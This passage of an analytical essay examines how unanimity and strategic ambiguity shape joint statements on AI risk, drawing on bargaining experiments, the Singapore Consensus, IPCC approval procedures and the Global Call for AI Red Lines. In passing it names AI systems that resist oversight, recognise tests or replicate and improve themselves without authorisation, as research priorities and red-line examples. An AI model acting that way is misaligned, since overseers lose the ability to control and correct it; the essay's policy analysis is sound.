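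Most of these experiments did not let players talk. Miller and Vanberg expected that talking might cause even more delay under unanimity, but Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, found that it eliminated the inefficiencies. Talking helps less when time is short. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of discussion raised the chance that the game would end with no deal, yet groups under unanimity still talked longer than those under majority rule.

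Larger groups also failed more often. But Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, expected the extra delay from unanimity to be greater in larger groups and did not find this. Their result counts against the idea that each additional veto makes agreement much harder, at least in groups small enough to study in a laboratory.

Delay can even be useful. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2024) studied games in which the amount to divide might grow if the players waited. Groups deciding by majority sometimes settled too early, and groups that needed unanimity did better when waiting was worthwhile. Scientists drafting a statement might benefit from a holdout if important test results are due next month.

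Language models have also made fewer changes when each one held a veto. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), AI agents with conflicting interests made a change in 15 of 24 cases under majority rule and in 2 of 24 under unanimity. Both changes made under unanimity benefited everyone. These results come from software, though, and are weak evidence about human scientists.

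The experiments suggest that giving everyone a veto tends to slow a group down, protects people whom a majority would ignore, and favours members who can do without a deal. They cannot show how often any of this happens when scientists edit prose. Players divided a known sum among strangers, and there was usually an obvious fair split. In the game with equal fallbacks, a 34–33–33 split passed 85% of the time and a 36–32–32 split only 57%. A sentence about extinction has no wording equivalent to an equal split. A good rewording can also please everyone, whereas one player's gain in the games always came from another. Scientists who work in the same field will meet again, so they may give way on one text in the hope of a favour on the next.

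### Pressure from employers and governments

Some signatories answer to people who are not at the meeting. An employee may believe a sentence is true and still refuse to sign it because their company would object. The other participants can argue with the employee but not with the company, and they may never learn the real reason for the refusal.

The publicly known cases of employers affecting joint statements on AI mostly concern whether someone could sign. Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the March 2023 pause letter. In May, he told The New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit his job at Google. Later that month, he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning. His case shows that a job can keep a famous scientist from signing a letter, but it does not show that Google asked him to stay silent.

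In 2020, Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru left after a dispute, and she and the company disagree about whether she resigned. "Stochastic Parrots", as the paper is known, appeared in 2021 and says in its acknowledgements that an employer had required some of the seven contributors to remove their names.

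In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising their concerns and that some of them feared retaliation. Anonymity let the six endorse the text, but it removed most of the value their names would have given it.

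None of these cases shows a company removing a sentence from a consensus statement. The Singapore Consensus organisers do not describe any company asking for a removal either, although employees of at least nine large AI and technology companies took part in 2026.

Governments can formally block wording in some scientific assessments. Officials from 195 countries approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues warn in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) that the officials' involvement may affect what those summaries emphasise or soften. The published accounts of the Singapore and IDAIS texts describe no comparable power.

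The 2026 contributors in Singapore included government employees from the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes, the EU's AI Office and an Indian ministry. Unlike the others, some of Singapore's own officials helped to coordinate the writing. A government with people on the drafting team can influence a text without threatening to leave. No contributor is listed with a US government affiliation. The organisers give no reason for this, and it could equally reflect American policy, who was invited or scheduling conflicts.

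Several of the leading Chinese participants are close to their government. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), Xue Lan is an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and academics in China often carry policy ideas to senior officials. Xue and Andrew Yao both belong to the Singapore committee. They have an obvious reason to avoid sentences that would embarrass Beijing, since they could lose their influence there by signing them.

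But these ties are not evidence that an official told either of them what to sign. Singer and colleagues describe a group of experts who seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and may have influenced China's leaders, so the experts and the leaders may be putting pressure on each other. Western scientists who advise their governments have a similar reason to be careful.

The Chinese state has put more direct pressure on researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States for security reasons. That advice alone would not have kept anyone from the IDAIS and Singapore meetings, which have all taken place in Europe or Asia.

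## Deletion, the lowest common denominator and the long list

If every signatory can veto any sentence, a joint text can contain only the sentences they all accept. These sentences are the group's lowest common denominator.

Suppose Ana accepts clauses 1, 2, 3 and 5 of a draft, Boris accepts 1, 3, 4 and 5, and Carla accepts 1, 2 and 3. Together they can sign only clauses 1 and 3. A majority vote would also keep clauses 2 and 5. A fourth member could shorten the text but not lengthen it, as in Tsebelis's theory of veto players.

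The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described the same pattern in negotiations between countries. In a 1980 book about fishing in the northeast Atlantic, he proposed the "law of the least ambitious programme". If every important party must agree to a measure, and the parties judge it only on its own merits, they will adopt no more than the least enthusiastic party will accept.

Both of Underdal's conditions can fail when scientists draft a statement. Organisers may not need everyone's agreement, because they can go ahead without a reluctant signatory. Scientists may also accept one clause in exchange for another instead of judging each on its merits.

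The law is easiest to see in a clause that contains a number. Suppose five scientists want to ask AI companies to spend at least a certain share of their research budgets on safety, and the highest shares they would sign are 40%, 33%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The strongest clause all five can sign is "at least 10%", however ambitious the other four are. If the scientists' limits were spread evenly between zero and 50%, the lowest limit would average about 2% in a group of 25 and about 0.6% in a group of 88. Similarly, if each scientist has an earliest deadline they would accept, the group has to use the latest of these. Real groups can do much better. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 *Science* paper with 25 authors, asked for at least a third.

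### The arithmetic of deletion

When a clause contains no number, drafters often have to either keep it whole or delete it. If each of n signatories independently accepts it with probability p, all of them accept it with probability pⁿ.

| Chance that each person accepts the clause | Survives 5 people | Survives 25 people | Survives 88 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 28% | 1% |
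| 99% | 95% | 78% | 41% |

If each person accepted each clause 95% of the time, a group of 25 that started with a 40-clause draft would keep about 11 clauses, and a group of 88 would usually keep none. For a clause to have an even chance of surviving in the larger group, each member would have to accept it 99.2% of the time.

These figures are far too pessimistic for most real texts. The 2026 Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors, yet its main report is 42 pages long. Either the contributors could not veto sentences, or their decisions were far from independent.

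### Why real texts keep more

Scientists in the same field read the same papers, so nearly all of them will accept most sentences in a draft, but a few sentences will divide them. Suppose each person has a 99.9% chance of accepting each clause in nine-tenths of the draft and a 51% chance of accepting each of the rest. The average acceptance rate is 95%, but a group of 25 would keep 88% of the clauses, compared with 28% if every clause had a 95% chance. A group of 88 would keep 82%, compared with 1%.

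In this version, the size of the group hardly affects the length of the text. Most of what disappears is the divisive tenth, and even a group of ten would lose almost all of it. Readers could get a long, detailed and well-supported text and still not learn what the scientists thought about the questions that divided them.

Organisers also choose whom to invite, and people who dislike a draft can decline to sign it. Suppose 100 scientists consider a statement with ten clauses, and each scientist independently has a 95% chance of accepting each clause. About 60 will accept all ten. The organisers could cut clauses until everyone was satisfied, or publish the statement unchanged with 60 names. The second option would not dilute the text, but the agreement among the signatories would partly reflect the absence of the other 40.

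Discussion also affects whether a clause survives. If it persuades half of the people who would have objected, the individual acceptance rate rises from 95% to 97.5%, and a clause's chance of surviving a group of 25 rises from 28% to 53%. Discussion can also turn people against a clause, for instance when one member spots an error that the others missed, in which case deleting the clause improves the text.

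Finally, people sign a statement as a whole, even when they disagree with parts of it. Moshe Vardi signed the 2023 pause letter although he disagreed with almost every line, so a letter containing only clauses that every signatory accepted would have been nearly empty. The intersection model describes groups whose members can contest individual clauses and think it worth the trouble. It fits small drafting meetings better than open letters, and the divisive sentences in a draft better than the rest.

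### Adding everyone's item

Many objections to a draft are complaints that something is missing. Core drafters can usually satisfy these by adding a sentence, and other members have little reason to object because an extra line on somebody else's subject barely affects them. When members drop an objection in exchange for an extra sentence, they break Underdal's second condition, and the text grows where his law predicts it would shrink.

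A ranking is much harder to agree on than a list, because it tells some members that their subject matters less than another. Suppose three scientists are choosing among three research topics:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Testing | Interpretability | Incident reporting |
| Boris | Interpretability | Incident reporting | Testing |
| Carla | Incident reporting | Testing | Interpretability |

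All three can accept a text that lists the three topics, but they cannot unanimously rank any topic above another because they disagree about every pair. Majority voting would not produce a ranking either, because a majority prefers testing to interpretability, interpretability to incident reporting, and incident reporting to testing.

The need for agreement can therefore make a list longer and its ranking weaker. A funder who reads it learns which subjects have supporters, but may get no help choosing between them.

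### The Singapore texts of 2025 and 2026

In the first Singapore Consensus, Tegmark and colleagues wrote that they had tried to include the terms and research topics suggested by people in universities, industry and civil society. That aim can conflict with their search for broad consensus, because it adds topics that only some contributors want, and a strict search for consensus would drop any topic that some contributors reject. They can achieve both aims only if most contributors tolerate topics they would not have chosen.

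Because the glossary had a disclaimer, contributors could accept its definitions of terms such as "alignment" without admitting that their own usage was wrong. The 2026 edition keeps the disclaimer but omits the sentence about including everyone's suggestions.

The treatment of topics in 2025 looks more like several lists merged together. Entry after entry ends with "frontiers" for future work, and there is no short list of places for a funder to start. Ashby's law, the principle from cybernetics that a controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls, appears twice, three pages apart, once in terms of "complexity" and once in terms of "expressivity". This repetition could come from drafters inserting separate suggestions from different people, or from drafters working in a hurry.

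| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Length of main text | 29 pages | 42 pages |
| Main research areas | 3 | 4 |
| Societal resilience | One paragraph | A six-page section, partly moved from elsewhere |
| Research on AI policy | Excluded | Excluded |
| Short list of urgent priorities | None | Three |
| Companion report | None | About 30 pages on managing the risks of AI agents |

Excluding policy research made agreement easier, whatever the reason for excluding it. Government officials and employees of rival companies are more likely to disagree about what governments should do than about whether tests of dangerous capabilities need to improve. When organisers set aside the most divisive subject at the start, they raise the acceptance rate for everything else without anyone having to delete anything.

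The boundary is not strict, however. Casper and Mindermann added a guide to the research priorities arranged by policy area. In their conclusion, they write that technical solutions will be "far from sufficient" without robust policies, and that treating AI as a race between global powers is bad for every country's population. People with very different views on regulation could accept both statements, since neither endorses a particular law. A request that policymakers set up systems for AI developers to report evidence is somewhat more specific.

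The 2026 main report adds entries on how AI models recognise tests, how companies use their own unreleased models, and how AI agents interact. It drops the 2025 entries on metrology (the science of measurement), explainability and targeted model editing. It also drops the entries on corrigibility, which means designing an AI system to accept correction or shutdown, and on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make unsafe to test safety methods.

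Another missing entry is unwanted distillation. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, and a company can use it to copy a rival's model. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. The 2025 Singapore text called for research on preventing unwanted distillation, but the 2026 main report does not discuss the problem. The 2026 report's contributors include employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, who were not on the 2025 list, but linking them to the omission would be a guess about motives.

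The deletion is weak evidence that a company objected. The entries on explainability and model editing disappeared in the same revision, and no company has an obvious reason to suppress those. The original passage also came out months after OpenAI's accusation, so the topic was not too sensitive for a joint text in 2025. The passage may have been cut to make room for something else.

The 2026 edition names three priorities as critical: preventing and preparing for misuse, making open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) safer, and developing tests and controls for AI systems that resist oversight. The list is selective, since it leaves out the effects of AI on jobs and mental health, among other subjects in the report. But the three priorities are broad. The first alone includes references to three of the four main sections, and together they include references to all four.

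The guide for policymakers is even less selective. It promises the research directions that experts judge most urgent, but lists about 35 under seven unranked headings, one of which is mental health. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge in their conclusion that "not all contributors agree on how to best prioritize" the objectives. The high level of agreement they report elsewhere is therefore mainly agreement that each subject deserves research.

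The second edition shows little sign of having become milder. In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues reported that experts disagreed widely about the risk of losing control of AI, with some considering it implausible and others likely. The 2026 edition omits that passage. It mentions "credible fears" among scientists that some AI systems could soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace", and warns that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible "within months or years". A lowest-common-denominator text would probably not include an image as vivid as invasive species. The image may have stayed because the contributors did not have to endorse every sentence.

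### Line-by-line approval of climate summaries

Researchers know much more about how consensus affects climate assessments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, published its first assessment in 1990. Since then, researchers have interviewed its authors, compared its drafts and checked its projections against what happened.

At the IPCC, lead authors write the first drafts, which then go through two rounds of scientific review. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* reports 782 authors and almost 200,000 review comments, or about 250 per author. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes the process as scientifically independent except at the final stage. Governments do have some earlier influence, because they decide what a report will cover.

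At the final stage, government delegates meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and every government has to accept it. Scientists attend and can reject changes that contradict the underlying chapters. This procedure comes close to the intersection model.

Delegates do sometimes delete a great deal. In Berlin in 2014, they cut almost three-quarters of a section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to lead the chapter behind it, complained afterwards that they would approve the section only without the text that made any individual government uncomfortable.

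That case is a nearly pure example of the lowest common denominator, but it was not typical. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach et al., 2016) compared successive versions of the summaries and found that government review and approval usually made them longer, by 17% to 53% in recent assessments. In politically sensitive cases where governments could not agree, the text shrank instead.

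Mach and colleagues also followed one summary through the whole process. Most of the changes came before the delegates met, when the authors revised their draft to make it clearer and more rigorous. The changes at the meeting put more weight on policy relevance, fuller sets of examples and the nuances of expert judgement. This is consistent with a draft in which delegates add to the uncontroversial sentences, which are the majority, and may delete the few divisive ones.

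Length is a poor measure of strength, though. A sentence can grow because someone adds a useful example or a qualification that removes most of its meaning. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of an IPCC lead author, suggests that writers may respond to critical comments by avoiding clear statements. Mach and colleagues found that some summaries became easier to read during government review and others did not, and that the finished summaries were about as readable as other professionally edited ones. These findings need not conflict, because readability formulas mostly measure the length of words and sentences, and a sentence that has become vague can still score well if it is short and simple.

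A determined group of authors can also get a controversial idea through. A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that people can emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. According to *Changing climate change*, it was among the most disputed subjects when governments met in September 2013 to approve a summary. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, and critics complained that one graph focused on carbon dioxide and ignored other greenhouse gases. The authors had expected resistance because of review comments and rumours, and had carefully backed up every sentence in the underlying chapter. The governments did approve the carbon budget, reportedly as the last part of the summary.

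### Caution without a veto

Scientists may also understate a danger when no government is involved. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies that compared IPCC projections with later observations. They concluded that the projections were more often too low than too high, and called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

Sea level is their clearest example. In its 2001 report, the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the actual rise between 1993 and 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also melted much faster than the models had predicted. None of the IPCC's projections at the time accounted for greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, which contains more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

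Brysse and colleagues report several exceptions to this pattern. The first IPCC report, in 1990, overestimated warming. Temperature projections in the next three reports, taken together, were roughly right. On hurricanes, the IPCC was slightly more forceful than a later panel of ten specialists with a wide range of opinions. Several of the studies also used overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had been fully independent.

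Brysse and colleagues attribute the caution to scientists valuing restraint and dispassion, and so demanding stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, rather than to consensus drafting. Scientists may also fear that critics will accuse them of exaggerating. They offer this explanation as a plausible hypothesis and note that each case could have other causes. If it is right, a scientist writing alone might be just as cautious as a committee, and removing the veto would not make the text any bolder.

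The West Antarctic ice sheet is a test case for whether agreement itself was the problem. In 2001, the IPCC judged that the ice sheet would be stable until 2100 and gave a highly uncertain upper limit for how fast it could disintegrate after that. By the time scientists were writing the 2007 report, observations had shown that parts of the ice sheet were losing ice surprisingly quickly, but the report gave no estimate of its future contribution to sea level. The report's table of projections left out any future acceleration in ice flow, and many readers remembered the numbers but missed the caveat that there was "no consensus" on how large this effect might be.

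For *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) studied IPCC documents and interviewed people who had been involved. They found that the estimate was missing mainly because existing models could not explain the new data. The IPCC had also changed the writing teams and the arrangement of chapters, which made it harder to deal with the uncertainty about the ice.

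None of the interviewees mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, so the omission doesn't fit the usual account of cautious members forcing bolder ones to give way. The ice-sheet group treated agreement as a condition for publishing a number, and when its members could not agree, they published none. Other IPCC groups handled similar uncertainty differently. The one that assessed how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide published the full range of plausible values with their probabilities. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the ice-sheet group could have published a range too.

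The 2007 text contained fewer predictions than the 2001 text, but it was more honest because new evidence had undermined the earlier consensus. Critics who measure dilution by counting lost predictions would call this a failure.

Review by many experts does not guarantee caution either. The same 2007 assessment included a badly wrong prediction that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The prediction was in a regional chapter, outside the summary that governments approve line by line. Exaggerated claims may survive most easily in the parts of a long report that few people read closely.

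### From climate reports to AI statements

The climate evidence is mixed on how consensus changes a text. Stavins's account supports the idea that consensus reduces a text to the lowest common denominator, while Mach and colleagues found that growth was more common. Brysse and colleagues found a tendency to understate, but they attribute it to scientists' habits. These results are easier to reconcile if deletion mainly affects the sentences that divide a group, and if some of the caution comes before anyone objects.

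Stavins's experience applies least to the AI texts, because none of them is known to have gone through line-by-line approval. It would be more relevant to a future AI report whose summary needed government approval. The finding that review adds text probably applies better, since it depends only on commenters asking for additions and writers finding it easier to agree. The Singapore Consensus grew between 2025 and 2026, which is consistent with this finding, although a year of new AI incidents would have lengthened the text anyway.

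In statements on AI risk, self-selection could cancel out or outweigh the caution that Brysse and colleagues describe. Governments nominate IPCC authors partly to cover different regions and fields, whereas people usually sign a warning about AI because they are worried, and those who think the danger is exaggerated don't sign.

Researchers could detect understatement in climate projections by comparing specific numbers with years of measurements. Few joint statements on AI contain predictions that can be checked this way. The 2026 Singapore text has at least one. It reports a broad expectation among scientists that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos will spread to other systems and disrupt cybersecurity "within months". The timing is vague, but the prediction is definite enough that later events could show it was overstated or understated.

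## Strategic ambiguity

Strategic ambiguity is wording that drafters deliberately leave open so that people who disagree can all accept it. It gives them an alternative to deleting a disputed sentence. Suppose Ana, Boris and Carla are drafting a sentence on how long outside testers should have with each new AI model. Ana wants twelve weeks, Boris wants eight, and Carla wants two and would refuse four or more. If they write "adequate time" instead of a number, all three can sign because each can read the phrase in their own way.

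The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg published a well-known defence of strategic ambiguity in 1984. Most people who taught or studied communication in organisations encouraged clarity, but Eisenberg argued that people have several goals, often conflicting, and that clarity may not serve all of them. Ambiguity promotes what he called "unified diversity", in which people support the same words while keeping their own views. It also makes organisations easier to change and amplifies whatever listeners already think of the speaker. If Geoffrey Hinton gives a vague warning, readers will probably fill the gaps with something sensible if they trust him and something silly if they don't.

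Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) describe one body of research that treats ambiguity as an obstacle to collective action and another that treats it as a resource.

Diplomats call the same practice "constructive ambiguity", a phrase often credited to Henry Kissinger. The standard example is Resolution 242, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously after the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. The English text calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without "the" before "territories". Israel took this to mean some of the territories, and Arab governments took it to mean all of them.

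People who sign an ambiguous sentence may disagree about the conclusion, unlike people in an incompletely theorised agreement, who share a conclusion and differ only in their reasons.

### A test for ambiguity

Critics often call a joint statement "vague" when they mean one of several things.

| Kind of wording | Example | What the signatories agree on |
|---|---|---|
| General | "Outsiders must test every AI model before release" | It covers every model |
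| Uncertain | "We do not know how long a proper test takes" | They do not know |
| Ambiguous | "Outside testers must have adequate time" | The words, but not how much time |
| Silent | No sentence about testing | Nothing on this subject |

A general sentence can be clear. "No AI system may launch a nuclear weapon" covers every system anyone will ever build, and its signatories would agree on how it applies to nearly all of them. An honest statement of uncertainty is also clear, because readers learn what the group doesn't know.

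A sentence is ambiguous if its signatories would disagree about whether it covers a particular case. If a company gave testers three weeks with a new model, Carla would consider that adequate and Ana would not, so "adequate time" is ambiguous. "At least eight weeks" avoids this problem because both would agree that the company had fallen short, even though Carla dislikes the rule.

Any sentence will fail the test if the case is strange enough. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noted that a rule against vehicles in a park clearly applies to cars, but people can argue about bicycles and roller skates. The test is therefore most useful with cases the signatories could have expected. Outsiders usually have to guess the answers from what the signatories have said elsewhere.

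The test cannot show whether drafters left the wording open deliberately. They may have been in a hurry or not noticed the second reading. Calling the ambiguity strategic requires evidence of their intentions, which is rare for joint texts on AI. The main exception is a campaign whose organiser explained his reasons at length on an internet forum.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly. The text is four short paragraphs, mostly describing dangers, including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the loss of human control. It then urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

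The call does not name any red lines, unlike the IDAIS *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which scientists had signed in Beijing the year before. About 200 prominent people had signed the call when it came out, and by July 2026 the campaign counted more than 300, along with over 90 organisations. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The organisations include PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds large AI models.

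The organisers give examples of possible lines in an FAQ below the call. They divide the examples into uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and control of nuclear weapons, and behaviours of AI systems, such as copying themselves without permission. The FAQ listed eight examples soon after the launch, and the organisers later added two, on children's safety and mass persuasion.

The organisers qualify these examples, writing that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that scientists and diplomats will have to settle the definitions. They add that the FAQ may not reflect the views of every signatory. They describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Critics of consensus drafting use that phrase as a complaint, but the organisers use it to argue that a treaty is feasible, since even rival governments want to avoid a disaster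 that would cross their borders.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA and was one of the call's two lead organisers, used his LessWrong thread, *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, to explain why the lines were missing. He wrote that the text was "intentionally broad" and that including a specific line "would have been likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team, he added, was too unsure how to word the lines, and he thought some of the versions they considered would have done more harm than good.

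Segerie's first reason for leaving lines out, that including them would make the project fail, is strategic ambiguity. The second, that nobody knows how to word them, is honest uncertainty, and it would have been enough to justify a sentence in the call admitting that its authors had not settled on any lines. The closest thing to that sentence is in the FAQ, which many people who read about the call in the news will never have opened.

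Segerie also said that the team had hesitated over whether to mention extinction and decided not to centre the call on it, because doing so "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing". The organisers wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead, partly because early signatories and advisers told them that policymakers would find this more concrete. By the definitions above, the call is silent on extinction rather than ambiguous about it. Readers rarely learn the reason for such an omission, but here an organiser confirmed that the team had left the word out to get more signatures.

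His account is probably accurate. Although he gave it while defending the campaign, he had little to gain from admitting that the wording depended on who would sign.

### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Segerie in the same thread. He was glad overall that the project existed, but none of the lines seemed "very red" to him, meaning bright and clear. He wrote that everyone would like a clear line and the hard part is deciding where it goes. He rewrote the call as a demand that governments agree by the end of 2026 to govern AI well, with governance that is "good and high-quality", and thought the original was not much more informative.

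When Segerie pointed to the FAQ, Habryka answered that its examples were ordinary targets for regulation. He invented three more in the same style, banning AI systems that threaten many people's jobs, spread inaccurate information or take water from places short of it. He thought all three were terrible policies and expected Segerie to reject them too, but he found nothing in the call that ruled them out. He argued that the organisers therefore had particular policies in mind and were collecting signatures without making clear what they were.

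Habryka expected the call to increase confusion and conflict later, because people "thought they were signing off on drastically different things". By the end of the exchange he was much less confident that the project had been good.

Segerie denied that the call was generic. It asks for an international agreement rather than local rules, prohibitions rather than voluntary tests, and enforcement by a fixed date. It names the risks the prohibitions should address and asks governments to build on thresholds AI companies have already adopted. The exact wording had to be negotiated, and the call was only the first step towards a negotiation.

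Segerie also argued that a line can be useful even if its position is arbitrary. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants may choose a limit such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. He said he would not care if somebody added or removed a zero, as long as there was a threshold. A technical body could define the details and update them as the science improved.

Segerie has the stronger argument about whether the call means anything, because a government that set up a voluntary testing scheme would not have done what it asks. But Habryka's prediction concerns what the signatories think they agreed to, and Segerie partly conceded it. "For this part, you might be right", he wrote, adding that the negotiations could be painful but that people had managed to agree on other treaties. He also thought the FAQ made it clear what people were signing, but this is hard to reconcile with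 its statements that the campaign is not focused on endorsing particular lines and that signatories may hold other views.

The phrase "red lines" is ambiguous. Suppose governments signed a treaty that only banned AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Some of the statement's signatories might celebrate, since the treaty would set an enforceable limit on a catastrophic risk. PauseAI could reasonably object that it would not slow down any AI company.

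### Testing the examples

One example in the FAQ would ban AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This might apply to a case Segerie reported in 2026 in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, where Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development. Someone from Anthropic could say that the company's managers had authorised all of this work. Someone from PauseAI could answer that the ban covers any system *capable* of improving itself without permission, even if it has had permission so far. They could also disagree about whether one general approval at the start of a project is explicit enough, and about how large an improvement must be to count as significant.

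The campaign's own experts ran into this problem in December 2025, when The Future Society brought 76 experts from 16 countries together in London to discuss what the lines should be. According to its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), participants noted that companies were already using AI systems to train and improve other AI systems. Because this happens gradually, they expected any limit to look arbitrary and be contentious. *Smokey, This Is Not Nam*, an essay on AI red lines, complains that a LessWrong debate about self-replication quickly turned into an argument over "does this count?" instead of what ought to change.

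More precise wording is possible. In his replies to Habryka, Segerie quoted a threshold from OpenAI's safety framework. Under it, the company would halt development if AI produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. People could still argue about what counts as a generation, but they would be arguing about a measurement, and many cases would fall clearly on one side of the threshold or the other.

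Another example would prohibit AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". Suppose a chatbot explains a standard laboratory technique to a student, saving them a few hours of research. The same technique is one of many steps in making a dangerous virus, and the chatbot would explain it to anyone. If "facilitate" means any help at all, the sentence prohibits most current chatbots. If it means help without which the attempt would fail, the sentence may prohibit none of them, depending on how one reads the test results. An executive at an AI company and a campaigner for a pause could both sign the sentence while disagreeing about whether it prohibits current chatbots.

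Habryka had first raised this problem about a different sentence. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had told the Security Council that AI must never lower "the barriers to acquiring or deploying prohibited weapons". Habryka replied that AI had already crossed that line, because current systems give a small amount of help. Segerie answered, correctly, that this was Guterres's wording and not the campaign's. But the campaign's verb has much the same weakness, and Habryka later said that AI had arguably crossed the campaign's line as well.

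Some of the other examples are clearer. Nearly all signatories would agree that a ban on generating sexual images of children covers an image generator that produces them on request, and that a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority covers a computer that can fire missiles on its own. They might not agree that the second ban covers a computer that recommends targets to a general who has five minutes to decide. Habryka's complaint that almost none of the examples are real red lines therefore seems too strong, but it applies to the two that matter most to people worried about losing control of AI or about engineered pandemics.

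### "Broad scientific consensus"

In October 2025, a month after the launch of the red lines campaign, the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement is about thirty words long and does specify a red line, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its signatories range from Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

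The consensus condition is clear when applied to 2025. The signatories would surely agree that scientists had not reached such a consensus then, so they were all asking for a ban to begin.

Signatories who support a ban on developing superintelligence might not agree on when it should end. Suppose that in 2030 a company publishes a method for controlling superintelligence, and 80% of AI researchers in a large survey think it would work. Hinton and Bengio are among the 20% who do not. One signatory might call that a broad consensus. Another might reply that there is no consensus while leading experts object, or that the survey should have left out researchers who work for AI companies. A third might accept the survey but ask how small the remaining risk must be for the project to count as safe.

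This helps explain how such different people could sign. Someone who wants a permanent ban can expect that scientists will never reach a consensus, while someone who hopes to build superintelligence in ten years can expect that they will. The drafters need not have planned this, since a thirty-word statement has no room to define consensus. Segerie quoted the same condition to Habryka, from a letter written at the Vatican, as an example of a "more aggressive" red line.

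The ambiguity would matter a great deal in a law. Unless the law named someone to decide whether the condition had been met, a company could claim that it had consensus and a critic could dispute that.

### What happened after ambiguous treaties

Supporters of ambiguity think it brings people into negotiations, where they can settle the details with more information and trust. Critics think it postpones the dispute until the stakes are higher and adds another over what everyone promised.

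The red lines campaign's FAQ lists past treaties mainly to show that rival governments can cooperate, so the list does not settle this question. The history of particular agreements provides evidence, although people tend to remember the ambiguous texts that caused trouble.

The UN's 1992 climate convention is probably the best argument for starting with ambiguous wording. Governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate without defining the word. They went on meeting every year, recognised a limit of 2°C of warming in 2010, and adopted a stricter goal in Paris in 2015. The ambiguity did start a negotiation, but the negotiation took eighteen years to produce its first temperature limit, and emissions rose for most of that time.

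The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993, lets them use toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". They had not agreed whether this allows anything stronger than tear gas. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of people, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia denied breaking the treaty. In 2021, the treaty's members voted, over Russian opposition, that spraying such chemicals is not legitimate law enforcement. The ambiguity helped governments conclude a treaty that led to the destruction of all declared chemical weapons, but it also left a gap that they took almost three decades to narrow.

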